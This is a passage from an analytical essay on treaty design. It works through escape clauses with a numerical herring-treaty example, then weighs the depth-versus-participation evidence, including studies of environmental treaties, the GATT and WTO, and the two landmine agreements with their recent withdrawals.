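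Besides complying or cheating, a government can use the escape clause, which lets it exceed its limit for one year if it pays a price, k. The other state does not retaliate, partly because it may want to use the clause itself later, and both return to the treaty the next year. A government complies when it would gain less than k by exceeding the limit, and uses the clause when it would gain more, as long as k is below a ceiling, K, at which paying would be as bad as losing the treaty. If k is above K, a government under severe pressure cheats without paying, and cooperation ends.

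A government pays without being forced to, because the other state would treat suspending its obligations without paying as cheating. The institution checks whether the government has paid and tells the other members. This is a much smaller role than imposing a penalty, and states may find it easier to accept.

If treaty members cannot agree on whether a government has met the requirements for using an escape clause, they cannot distinguish an escape from a violation. Those requirements must therefore involve something observable. A trade minister can compensate for a suspension by lowering another tariff, which foreign exporters will notice. Other treaties rely on publicity, as Helfer notes, by making a government disclose the suspension to an international monitoring body.

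The government must also be able to pay when it needs the escape clause. In the model, k costs the same in every year, but a crop failure that makes Norland want to exceed its limit may also leave it without money for compensation. Norland could more easily manage a smaller catch limit in later years, and inspectors could check it, but the other members would have to wait and trust Norland to accept the cut when it fell due.

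### A worked example

Suppose δ is 0.8 and each state has a one-in-ten chance of a crop failure each year, independently of the other. A failure raises the gain from cheating from 1 to 12. At this discount factor, losing some amount in every later year is as bad as losing four times that amount today, so each state loses at most 4 × 2, or 8, if cooperation ends. That loss is enough to deter cheating in a normal year but not after a crop failure, because 12 is more than 8. Without an escape clause, the first failure in either country ends the treaty, on average after about five years.

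If the treaty adds an escape clause with a price of 4, Norland complies in a normal year because using the clause would gain it only 1. After a crop failure, it uses the clause, and so does its neighbour.

| Crop failure in | Chance | Norland's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 0.81 | 3 |
| Norland only | 0.09 | 15 − 4 = 11 |
| The neighbour only | 0.09 | 0 |
| Both states | 0.01 | 1 − 4 = −3 |

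Norland's expected payoff is 2.43 + 0.99 + 0 − 0.03, or 3.39 a year. If it exceeded its limit without paying, it would save 4 now but receive 1 instead of 3.39 in every later year. That loss is worth 4 × 2.39, or 9.56, today, which is more than the 4 it would save, so Norland pays and the treaty survives.

So Norland would pay at most 9.56 in an emergency to keep a treaty whose usual price is 4. The ceiling K, the highest usual price that governments would actually pay, is somewhat lower, at about 7.97, because a higher usual price makes the treaty less valuable. At a price of 9, for example, the expected payoff would be 2.89 and a government that lost the treaty would be only 7.56 worse off, so none would pay.

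A price can also be too low. At 0.5, Norland would use the clause even in a normal year, since it would gain 1 by doing so. Its neighbour would do the same, so both would overfish every year and pay 0.5 for permission. Each would be left with 0.5, half of what it would get with no treaty.

| Arrangement | Result | Average yearly payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | Both overfish | 1 |
| Treaty without an escape clause | Ends at the first crop failure | 2.59 |
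| Price of 0.5 | Both use the clause every year | 0.5 |
| Price of 1.1 | Used only after a crop failure | 3.68 |
| Price of 4 | Used only after a crop failure | 3.39 |
| Price of 9 | Nobody pays, so the treaty ends at the first crop failure | 2.59 |

The averages use the discount factor to give later years less weight. The best price here is just above 1, the lowest that prevents routine use, because the payment benefits nobody. If emergencies varied more in size, a higher price would also deter use in the milder ones, and the negotiators would have to weigh that deterrence against the larger payments.

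With a price of 4, each state does better than the 3 it would get if both always complied, because using the clause in an emergency gains a state 12 and loses its neighbour only 3, and each is equally likely to have the emergency. In the joining condition, F therefore rises by more than G falls. Compared with full compliance, Norland's yearly average rises by 0.72 from years when it alone uses the clause, and falls by 0.27 from years when only its neighbour does and by 0.06 from the rare years when both do.

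If a suspension did the other side much more harm, so that being exploited for a year left a state with −27 instead of 0, the treaty would average 0.96, slightly worse than no treaty. This may be one reason escape clauses are rare in arms control. Rosendorff and Milner report that most of the Strategic Arms Limitation agreements had none, and neither did the treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles, though some arms treaties allowed withdrawal. Their explanation is that arms control involves fewer domestic surprises than trade, because interest groups are less organised and the military often takes part in the negotiations. Under either explanation, the argument from trade applies less well to security treaties.

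### What the model leaves out

Rosendorff and Milner say that with an escape clause, cooperation can hold at any discount factor if the price of escape is low enough, but they count paying to escape as cooperation. In the herring treaty, the price must be above 1 to prevent routine use, and governments with a discount factor below about 0.27 would not pay even that. The clause greatly lowers the minimum discount factor needed for cooperation, from about 0.86 to about 0.27, but still excludes very impatient governments.

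The two states in the model are identical, but the debate about participation is mostly about states that differ. Rosendorff and Milner expect a government that can absorb shocks easily to want a high price, and one that lobbies can easily capture to want a low one, but they leave the bargaining between such states to later research. Suppose that only Norland ever has crop failures. With a price of 4, Norland averages 3.8 and its neighbour 2.7. The neighbour still does better than it would without a clause, when the first failure would end the treaty and it would average 2.21. But it loses from Norland's emergencies and gets nothing in return. If Norland paid the price to its neighbour as compensation, the neighbour would average 3.1, slightly more than under full compliance. Who receives the payment may therefore decide whether the steadier state wants the clause, which is not an issue when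 the states are identical.

More members would create further difficulties. Koremenos and colleagues ask how well the scheme would work if many states used the clause at once, and whether threats to punish nonpayment would still be credible in a large group. If thirty states share the herring, each may leave retaliation to the others.

The model gives less support to the claim that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Rosendorff and Milner's proof shows that a treaty with a clause can survive among less patient governments. It does not show that states agree on terms sooner, because the two states in the model are identical and have nothing to fight over. Rosendorff and Milner argue separately that an escape clause lets states change the distribution of gains later. No government knows whether it will need the clause more than the others, so each has less reason to hold out over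 the original terms. They also cite scholars of the trade regime, such as John Ruggie, who thought that states would never have signed the economic agreements after the Second World War without safeguards for their domestic economies. These are informed judgements about negotiations that succeeded, so they have the same weakness as the project's case studies.

States can also hold out over the terms of the escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner themselves observe that much of the bargaining in trade talks concerns escape clauses and exceptions. Disputes about antidumping duties, which governments impose on imports they consider unfairly cheap, impeded agreement on both the North American Free Trade Agreement and the treaties that created the WTO.

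The political scientist Alexander Wendt, whom the project invited to criticise its work, objected that it assumes states know what might happen and how likely each outcome is, whereas in practice they may face events that nobody has imagined. Koremenos and colleagues accept the criticism. A priced clause still works well in an emergency larger than anyone expected. If a crop failure made cheating worth 50 instead of 12, Norland would still rather pay 4 than lose the treaty. The greater difficulty is a rise in the ordinary temptation to cheat. If a new market for herring raised the normal gain from cheating from 1 to 5, a price of 4 would be too low, and governments would start to use the clause in ordinary years.

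States can also make a treaty more flexible without an escape clause. Helfer lists informal methods such as reading an ambiguous term in their own favour, withholding money from the treaty's institutions, and quietly not complying. If a government loses less by these methods than the k it would bear for using the official escape, it has little reason to use that escape. Trade practice also departed from the model because compensation became rare and governments instead had to show that their circumstances met set criteria.

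### How often treaties contain these clauses

Fewer than a fifth of the agreements in Koremenos's 2016 sample have an escape clause, and rights to leave are far more common. This is consistent with the theory, because a treaty may not need both provisions and some subjects involve few emergencies. But the figures do not support the stronger claim that states rarely accept binding obligations without an escape clause.

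It is also surprising that, in an earlier random sample of 149 agreements, 24 percent of the human rights agreements had an escape clause, compared with 5.4 percent of the economic ones. Rosendorff and Milner, who developed their theory for trade, write that almost all trade agreements have some form of safeguard. Their claim and the sample figures could both be true if few of the economic agreements in the sample were about trade. The figures count against Wendt's expectation that states would prefer rigid rules in human rights because they see such rules as a matter of right and wrong.

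The escape clauses in human rights treaties let governments suspend certain rights during a national emergency. Many lawyers feared that repressive governments would abuse these clauses. Helfer describes a study he wrote with Emilie Hafner-Burton and Christopher Fariss, covering 1976 to 2007. It found that stable democracies with strong courts and voters who could remove the government were the most likely to use the clauses. Governments in countries with weak courts had little need for formal permission, since they did not expect anyone to hold them to the treaty. A second study, by Eric Neumayer, found that autocracies increased their violations during declared emergencies, including violations of rights that the treaties never allow governments to suspend. It found no such increase in democracies.

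These findings suggest that an escape clause is worth most to a government that expects consequences for a violation. In the joining condition, F is small if P, the expected penalties, is small. Adding an escape clause would therefore do little to attract members to a weak treaty, but could do much more for a strict one. The studies cover domestic courts and voters, so they are only indirect evidence about states that fear international penalties.

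Withdrawal clauses vary by subject too. In a 2010 study described by Helfer, Koremenos and Nau found them in 60 percent of 142 agreements. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the sample was bilateral, and Helfer suspects that the clauses are more common in treaties with many members. Koremenos and Nau also found that agreements with an enforcement problem tend to require longer notice of withdrawal. A notice period works somewhat like a penalty for using an escape clause, since the departing state remains bound for a time while the others prepare their response.

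Unlike a temporary suspension, a right to withdraw lets a state threaten the treaty's future. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural body, to press their members to change course, and it later rejoined both. Such a threat is strongest when the other members need the state's money or participation. A withdrawal clause that persuades a powerful state to join can therefore also help it renegotiate the terms later. Helfer points out that a government also has less reason to invest in complying if it expects its partners to leave.

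## The case that deeper treaties need not lose members

A deeper treaty could lose members, keep them or attract more, although both the enforcement school and the defenders of escape clauses assume that strict terms keep states away. In the joining condition, a deeper treaty raises a state's cost of complying (C), so states that were only just willing to join should drop out. But it also raises their gain from other members' restraint (G), and drafters can ask more of some members than of others.

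### One limit for all or a limit for each

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that more members mean less depth only if all members must adopt the same policy. He was responding to a model that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom published in 1998. In his version, eleven states differ in how much they want to pollute a shared sea, and the members vote on a single limit. Under simple majority rule, the member in the middle gets the limit it prefers. That member is the sixth-cleanest state if all eleven join, but the third-cleanest if only the five cleanest join, which makes the limit much stricter. Admitting reluctant states therefore loosens the limit for everyone.

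Gilligan objects that many treaties do not set the same requirement for every member. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, gave industrialised countries different emission targets. In his model, each state can have a separate limit. A state's loss is the square of the gap between its own pollution and the amount it would choose for itself, plus the sum of the squares of the other states' pollution.

Suppose two clean states would each choose to emit 1 unit, and Norland, which has heavier industry, would choose 2.

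| Arrangement | Each clean state's pollution | Norland's pollution | Each clean state's loss | Norland's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Treaty between the clean states only | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| One limit for all three | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Separate limits | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Stricter separate limits | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.96 | 0.96 |

No common limit would persuade Norland to join, because even the one it dislikes least, two thirds of a unit, leaves it worse off than having no treaty. With separate limits, Norland can cut its pollution to 1.5 units while the clean states stay at 0.5 units, and all three do better than without a treaty. The clean states have no reason to pollute more to please Norland, because Norland also wants their pollution to be low. They may cut more than they would have without Norland, as in the last row, in return for a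 larger cut from Norland.

Gilligan proves a general version of this result. Adding a member never loosens the existing members' limits, except that the state proposing the treaty may take part of the gain by polluting more. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5, and a treaty among all five reduces it to about 2.2. Under the five-state treaty, the fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third, while the proposer cuts by about half and the other three by almost 90 percent.

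This result depends on the strong assumption that a refusal by any invited state blocks the whole treaty, and that everyone keeps polluting while the talks continue. Norland would do best if the other two went ahead without it, since its loss would then be only 0.5. The fifth state in Gilligan's example would also prefer to be outside, but it joins because its refusal would block the treaty. Gilligan acknowledges that the assumption is a limitation, since real treaties usually enter into force without every relevant state.

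Many treaties require a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes such rules as a response to states' uncertainty about whether others will cooperate. But a threshold puts no pressure on a state if the treaty can take effect without that state, so drafters may also need to penalize states that stay out, as the ozone treaty's trade measures do.

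Some subjects also don't allow a separate limit for each country. Countries that share a currency have one money supply, and a complete ban on a weapon sets everyone's limit at zero. When the European Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated. Gilligan expects treaties that require a single policy to have fewer members.

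Enforcement often resembles a single policy too, because it applies to every member. The herring treaty could give Norland a generous catch limit, but Norland would still be subject to the treaty's tribunal. The drafters could let Norland opt out of the tribunal, but then the penalties would not apply to the state that most needed them. Gilligan's argument therefore supports unequal obligations more than it supports strict penalties for reluctant states.

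### Ratifications of 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. They examined 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. By 2006, between 1 and 180 states had ratified each one. The researchers recorded from the texts whether each treaty had certain features, including numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, which they expected to deter states, and dispute settlement and aid, which they expected to attract them.

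They used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely. It estimates how each feature changes the expected number of ratifications when the other measured features stay the same, and it accounts for how many years each treaty had been open. Each effect multiplies the expected number of ratifications. The coefficient for numerical targets is −0.356, and e^−0.356 is 0.70, so a treaty with targets is expected to have 30 percent fewer ratifications than a similar treaty without them. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the standard errors in the article.

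| Feature | Change in ratifications, in percent | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30 | −49 to −4 |
| Monitoring | +6 | −22 to +43 |
| Enforcement | +6 | −22 to +44 |
| Dispute settlement | +29 | +1 to +65 |
| Aid to all members | +79 | +21 to +165 |
| Aid to developing countries | +648 | +362 to +1,111 |

Bernauer and colleagues conclude that policymakers don't necessarily have to weaken global treaties to gain members. In their model, targets multiply the predicted number of ratifications by 0.70, while aid to developing countries multiplies it by 7.48, so a treaty with both has about 5.2 times as many predicted ratifications as one with neither. The ozone protocol, which has targets, monitoring, enforcement and a fund for developing countries, had 164 ratifications, compared with the 145 the model predicts.

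The finding on enforcement is less certain than this conclusion suggests. The estimates for monitoring and enforcement are close to zero, but the intervals are wide. The data are consistent with an enforcement clause reducing a treaty's membership by a fifth or increasing it by two fifths.

The effect of targets is uncertain as well. An earlier paper, *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, also covered more than 200 global environmental treaties but found only a small, statistically insignificant effect. The later study's estimate might be too small, because the study counts a treaty as having targets even if they apply to only some members. Most developing countries could ratify the Kyoto Protocol without accepting an emission target, so their ratifications do not show that states accept demanding targets. These ratifications fit Gilligan's argument better, but the later study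 did not test that argument because it did not separate common limits from individual ones.

For dispute settlement, the increase came mainly from clauses that refer disputes to an outside body such as the International Court of Justice. Elaborate procedures within the treaty had no significant effect. Bernauer and colleagues infer that weaker procedures attract states and that stronger ones do not deter them. But a referral clause may require little of states. The UN climate convention, for example, only urges parties to take a dispute to the court if negotiation fails.

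Treaties that created their own secretariat had 34 percent fewer ratifications than treaties without one, although Bernauer and colleagues had expected secretariats to attract states by offering advice and help. They suggest that these treaties may have had more ambitious agendas. If so, ambition does deter states, in ways their other measures missed. The effect was no longer significant when they excluded protocols, which left 143 treaties.

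### Mild enforcement clauses and severe penalties

The study records enforcement as either present or absent. Bernauer and colleagues tried finer scales, but many of the categories contained too few treaties and coding became less reliable. A clause that allows severe trade sanctions therefore counts the same as one that creates a committee to discuss violations. Their example of an enforcement provision is a body that reviews how the Kyoto Protocol is working, not the protocol's 1.3-tonne deduction for each excess tonne.

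They say they cannot fully rule out that most of the monitoring and enforcement clauses in their data are little more than nominal. If so, governments that know this have no reason to stay away. The lack of a visible effect would then show that weak clauses don't deter states from joining, but it would be little evidence about penalties severe enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Few of the environmental agreements in Downs's sample specified any penalty.

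Treaties that were never concluded are also missing from the data. Suppose negotiators propose automatic trade sanctions in ten talks, and powerful states object each time. Four of the talks collapse. In the other six, the negotiators replace the sanctions with a compliance committee, and most states ratify. The data would then include six popular treaties with an enforcement clause but none of the ten original proposals. This is the same selection problem as before, but it affects membership rather than compliance.

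Bernauer and colleagues reply that the number of ratifications would not vary so much if negotiators had already adapted treaties to suit everyone. The variation does show that negotiators fail to satisfy every state, but not that they kept the penalties that powerful states disliked, since some treaties may get fewer ratifications because their subjects concern fewer countries. Bernauer and colleagues also say that the trade-off may exist at the bargaining stage. They probably underestimate how much targets deter states, they say, and may also underestimate how much monitoring and enforcement do.

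The strength of enforcement matters because the clauses that states accept most easily may change their behaviour least. YFile, York University's news site, reports on a study of treaties in fields including the environment, human rights and security. The study found that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice with the potential to make these treaties more effective. Complaint, oversight and transparency clauses were not associated with better results.

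### The weight of each ratification

The study also counts a great power and a microstate equally. Its data record 109 ratifications of the Kyoto Protocol, 45 more than the model predicts. By this measure Kyoto was unusually successful at attracting members, even though the United States, one of the world's largest emitters, never ratified.

Bernauer and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis for groups of countries with different populations, incomes and political systems. Their main findings hold in each group, which suggests that small, poor states do not account for all the results. But even a group limited to the richest tenth of the world's countries has almost twenty members, and the United States counts no more than any other, so the test can't show whether a clause deters two or three great powers without affecting the rest of the group.

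The estimated effect of aid may be misleading for the same reason. Developing countries make up most of the world's states, so aid that persuades them can multiply the number of ratifications. The effect was stronger among the poorest countries. Negotiators are also more likely to include aid when they need many developing countries to join, so part of the increase may reflect the treaty's subject rather than the aid. Either way, negotiators can learn little from the 648 percent increase about how to attract a rich state that objects to a court.

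*An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* (Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab, 2023) found that agreements' characteristics were the main influence on participation and that countries' decisions affected one another. Regional agreements were two and a half times as likely to be ratified as global ones. Environmental lobbying increased participation, while industrial lobbying had no statistically significant effect.

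A higher chance of ratification does not necessarily produce a larger treaty. If 30 percent of 190 countries ratify a global agreement, it has 57 members. A regional agreement open to 20 countries has only 15 members if 75 percent of them ratify. Fifteen members may be enough to manage a fishery that those 20 countries share, but they may be too few to address a global problem unless they include the countries responsible for most of it. Bellelli and colleagues therefore stress the importance of getting key players to ratify early.

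### The trade regime as its membership grew

Even if depth does not deter states from joining, a treaty may achieve less as more states join. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a 2021 conference draft, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge tested this on the GATT and the WTO. They accept that comparisons of treaties at their founding, including the study by Bernauer and colleagues, find little sign of a trade-off, but claim that one can develop later.

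They estimated how much more two countries trade when both are members. They call this "de facto depth", though it is closer to what Raustiala calls effectiveness. Their main analysis uses 681,086 yearly observations of one country's imports from another between 1948 and 2012, and allows for lasting differences between pairs of countries and for changes within each country, such as economic growth. They then examined whether the effect of joint membership changed with the number of members.

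When the GATT had 10 members, joint membership raised imports by about 20 percent. By the mid-1960s, when it had about 60 members, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The WTO began in 1995 with 98 members, by the draft's count, and joint membership then raised imports by about 48 percent. This effect also became indistinguishable from zero as membership approached 148 in 2005. The size of the WTO decline is unclear, because the 48 percent figure corresponds to the draft's reported starting effect of 0.39 on a logarithmic scale, but the coefficients in its table imply about 0.67.

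When Bearce and colleagues used another method, which includes pairs of countries with no trade, the GATT had no detectable effect at any membership size, while the WTO's effect lasted until it had between 125 and 135 members. With a different dataset and fewer controls, the GATT's effect shrank but never disappeared. The evidence for a decline is therefore more consistent for the WTO than for the GATT.

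Bearce and colleagues attribute the decline to the requirement for consensus, because each country that joined could block new rules. When the GATT restricted tariffs, governments could still protect their industries through measures such as other trade barriers or an undervalued currency, which members could not agree to prohibit. Under the GATT, a country could also block a ruling against itself. The WTO's reverse consensus removed that veto, but new trade rules still required consensus.

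The study can't separate this explanation from several others. The number of members grew almost every year, so anything else that gradually reduced the benefit of joint membership would look like an effect of size. Countries that joined later may have had less to gain, which would lower the average benefit without weakening the treaty for earlier members. Because both organisations worked by consensus, the comparison doesn't show whether a large organisation with majority voting would have done better.

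A veto may not help to attract members. Bernauer and colleagues tested whether environmental treaties that required unanimous decisions had more ratifications and found no significant effect. But removing the veto from a treaty's text may not remove it in practice. The 1947 GATT allowed decisions by majority vote, but its members soon made consensus the normal practice.

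## The case for a strict treaty without the great powers: two landmine agreements

States that want a demanding rule can also avoid a veto by negotiating without the governments that would block it. They put the rule into force among themselves and admit others later. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued for admitting states in sequence and examined admission standards and the order and speed of entry.

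States concluded two treaties on landmines within a year and a half, which allows an unusually close comparison. The first, of May 1996, restricts antipersonnel mines, and the United States, China and Russia have all joined it. None of the three has joined the second, of September 1997, which bans the mines, or the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court.

### Starting narrow and deep

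In the example of the eleven states around the polluted sea, the five cleanest, voting alone, would choose a much stricter limit than all eleven would together. The other six can join later, once cleaner technology or a new government makes the strict limit acceptable to them. The treaty can then have the same members as one that all eleven joined at the start, but a stricter limit.

The order of entry protects the limit only if each candidate's preferences change before it enters or the voting rules protect the founders' bargain. Otherwise, latecomers that still wanted to pollute more would loosen the limit once they had a simple majority. Gilligan also doubts that the best-known institutions grew this way. The IMF opened in 1946 with thirty-nine members, and the GATT admitted India, one of the most protectionist states in the world, in 1948. Much of the GATT's later growth came from former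 colonies of its members, which could join easily.

Reluctant states also need a reason to join. Supporters of weapons bans rely largely on stigma, the damage to a government's reputation from using a weapon that most states have renounced. In the joining condition, stigma lowers O, the value of staying outside. It requires little of the members, but it works only on governments that care what other states or their own voters think.

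### A restriction and a ban

One of the two landmine agreements is Amended Protocol II, the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, which is part of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The other is the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* of antipersonnel mines, usually called the Ottawa Convention after the city where states signed it.

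| Subject | Amended Protocol II (1996) | Ottawa Convention (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Allowed if mines are detectable and either self-destruct or lie in marked, fenced and monitored areas | Banned |
| Production and stockpiles | No general limit | Production banned, and stockpiles destroyed within four years |
| Extra time | A joining state may defer some technical standards until nine years after the protocol's entry into force | Ten years to clear mined land, with renewable extensions of up to ten years |
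| Relief in war | Marking and monitoring duties lapse while enemy action makes them impossible | None |
| Reservations | Several states have made them | Prohibited |
| Checks | Annual reports and consultation | Annual reports, requests for clarification and fact-finding missions |
| Withdrawal | One year's notice, but no exit during a war | Six months' notice with reasons, but no exit during a war |

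According to the protocol's text, published by the United Nations, at most 10 percent of self-destructing mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. An army that lays 10,000 such mines could leave up to ten working after four months. Mines without this mechanism can last much longer, so the protocol requires soldiers to fence and watch the area and clear it before they leave.

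China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine all deferred some of these standards. The nine years ran from December 1998, when the protocol entered into force, so states that joined later had less time. Russia joined in March 2005 and got less than three years. Not every military power needed the grace period, since the United States, India, Israel and South Korea joined without deferring.

Some states also limited their duties through declarations. South Korea declared that "cessation of active hostilities", which triggers the duty to clear mines, will occur only when a peace settlement replaces the armistice on the Korean peninsula. The United States declared that it would not recognise any international tribunal's jurisdiction to prosecute an American for violating the protocol. When states adopted the text, China said that the rule on mines scattered by aircraft or artillery did not prohibit antivehicle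 mines without an effective self-destruction mechanism, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The rule requires this mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

The Ottawa Convention makes allowances mainly for states that lack the capacity to comply. A member that cannot clear its mined land in ten years may ask for more time, but it must explain its progress, its finances and the obstacles, and the other members decide by majority vote. No procedure lets a member ask to lay new mines. However, the treaty's definition of banned mines leaves out antivehicle mines, even those that explode when somebody tampers with them.

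The members also made it hard for states that join later to weaken the treaty. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote and binds only the states that accept it, so the founders can keep the original ban even if later members vote to loosen it. For the same reason, the founders cannot impose a stricter ban on later members.

The ban is deep, but almost none of its enforcement is automatic. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask it for an explanation, which is due within 28 days. The members can then vote to send up to nine experts for up to 14 days. If the experts find a problem, the members can ask the state to correct it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. The convention sets no penalty for a state that refuses, so the great powers that stayed out were rejecting the ban itself more than any threat of punishment.

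### The price refused at Oslo

The CCW states adopted their protocol by consensus, so the most reluctant government could hold out for weaker terms. In April 1996 Werner Ehrlich, an Austrian diplomat frustrated by the lack of progress, drafted a complete ban that gave states one year to destroy their stockpiles and five to clear mined land. Canada then led a separate process for states that wanted a ban. At its final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, if consensus failed, two thirds of the participants could decide the matter, so no state had a veto.

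The United States joined this process late and set four conditions. It wanted an exception for the mines that defended South Korea and a definition that excluded the antipersonnel mines it packed with antitank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing them. It also wanted the option of delaying some obligations for nine years, as the CCW protocol allowed, and a right to withdraw when vital national interests were under threat.

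Most of the governments leading the process refused, with strong support from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups. They feared that an exception for Korea would lead other governments to demand one for their own borders. An exemption for American mixed systems would also have let a rich army keep mines while poorer ones gave up theirs. President Bill Clinton announced on 17 September that the United States would not sign. The next day some 90 countries accepted the final text, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

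The drafters were willing to give states more time to comply, as long as the extra time was the same for every state and did not apply to the ban on using mines. They allowed four years to destroy stockpiles and ten to clear mined areas, while Ehrlich's draft had allowed one and five.

The CCW also keeps a state bound until the end of a war if its notice of withdrawal has not already taken effect. The United States had accepted that limit for rules it could follow while fighting, but in the dispute over withdrawal it resisted a similar limit for a weapon it expected to use. An exit right is worth more when a treaty demands more of a state, which fits the earlier evidence that escape options matter most in strict treaties.

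It is uncertain whether the concessions would have secured American membership, since two thirds of the Senate would still have had to approve the treaty. They would not by themselves have brought in Russia or China. But refusing them had a drawback, because if the United States had joined with a nine-year delay, it would have had to give up most of its antipersonnel mines by the late 2000s, while as a nonmember it could change its policy whenever a new administration wished.

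### Members and outsiders since 1997

At its peak in 2025 the Ottawa Convention had 166 members, according to *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaign's annual Landmine Monitor. The protocol had 106. The stricter treaty therefore had 60 more members, which is consistent with Bernauer and colleagues' finding that demanding treaties need not have few members. But the protocol's members include the largest military powers.

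Members of the Ottawa treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Nonmembers that recently used mines include Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, according to the 2026 Monitor, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

The United States is a mixed case for the stigma argument. It limited its own use of antipersonnel mines for years, perhaps because of stigma, but it decided in 2024 to send them to Ukraine, and the Trump administration reversed the earlier limits in 2025. The Monitor also cites images suggesting that American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The Ottawa Convention, which the United States has not joined, does not ban antivehicle mines, so the images are weaker evidence of a return to antipersonnel mines than they may seem.

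Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Landmine Casualties Hit 4-Year High as States Exit Ban Treaty*. Total casualties rose by about 10 percent to 6,929 in 2025, the highest since 2020, and 84 percent of them were civilians, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

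These figures are a poor measure of the ban's effect on its members. They include victims of unexploded shells and bombs, and of mines that armies laid years ago. Half of the 2025 casualties occurred in two countries, with 1,891 in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Neither country belongs to the Ottawa Convention, and neither appears on the United Nations list of parties to the more flexible protocol.

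### Whether the ban changed its members' conduct

Many governments were already giving up mines before the ban existed, so the selection problem applies here too. Hungary, for example, began destroying its stockpile in August 1996, more than a year before the Oslo conference. When it joined the CCW protocol in January 1998, it reported that the work was 40 percent complete. It also announced an end to production. Crediting the Ottawa Convention with all of Hungary's destroyed mines would therefore exaggerate the treaty's effect.

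But Hungary's own promise contained an escape clause. Hungary would not use mines unless "a significant deterioration in the national security environment" made a change of policy necessary. The Ottawa Convention has no such condition. For a government like Hungary's, much of the treaty's depth lay in giving up the right to change that policy when threatened. Years of compliance in peacetime could not show whether a government would keep that promise under threat.

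The states that have left the treaty are rearming, which is some evidence that it constrained its members. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, The National reports. If these governments would have done everything the ban required anyway, they would have less need to rebuild their stocks. Their plans do not show what stocks they would have kept through the quieter years without the treaty, since budgets and military doctrine also changed.

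The ban is also hard for the enforcement school to explain. It required members to destroy weapons, had no penalties, and lost no members for about 25 years. Downs could reply that most members had little to gain from cheating because they did not expect to fight a war in which mines would matter. The war in Ukraine changed that expectation for some members.

### The withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

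Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the convention, citing the security situation in their region. Their withdrawals, the first in the convention's history, took effect in December 2025 for the Baltic states, January 2026 for Finland and February 2026 for Poland. Lebanon has since joined, which brings the membership to 162.

All five states had followed the treaty's procedure for withdrawal, but their departure considerably reduced its membership in Europe. In late 2025, 97 percent of NATO members and every EU member belonged to the treaty, according to UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). After the withdrawals, 26 of NATO's 32 members and 22 of the EU's 27 remained.

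The joining condition helps to explain why the withdrawals cluster near Russia. Russia never joined, so its neighbours gave up mines without Russia doing the same. That mattered little while a Russian attack seemed unlikely. As an attack came to seem more likely, the disadvantage of going without mines (C) grew, but the gain from other states' restraint (G) did not. A treaty that starts without the great powers is therefore weakest among the members most exposed to one of them. However, the threat alone does not explain the withdrawals, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed.

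Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state at war when the six-month notice period expires remains bound until the fighting ends. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports that Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025. On 18 July it instead claimed to suspend the convention's operation. The 2026 Monitor reports that Ukraine has used and produced antipersonnel mines, including some that it made with 3D printers and dropped from drones.

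Landmine Monitor calls the suspension "unlawful under the treaty", and Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged governments to reject it. The legal objection is strong. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, and the convention gives them no right to suspend that promise. General treaty law lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but normally only if the parties did not foresee the change. The drafters foresaw that a member might be at war, because they wrote a rule about withdrawing during one.

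Ukraine and the five states that left must still follow some rules on mines, because all six belong to Amended Protocol II. Their antipersonnel mines must be detectable, and mines that do not self-destruct must lie in marked and monitored areas unless enemy action makes this impossible. The weaker treaty thus limits what a state can do after it leaves the stronger one, although its enforcement depends almost entirely on consultation and national courts.

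### Whether a wartime escape clause would have helped

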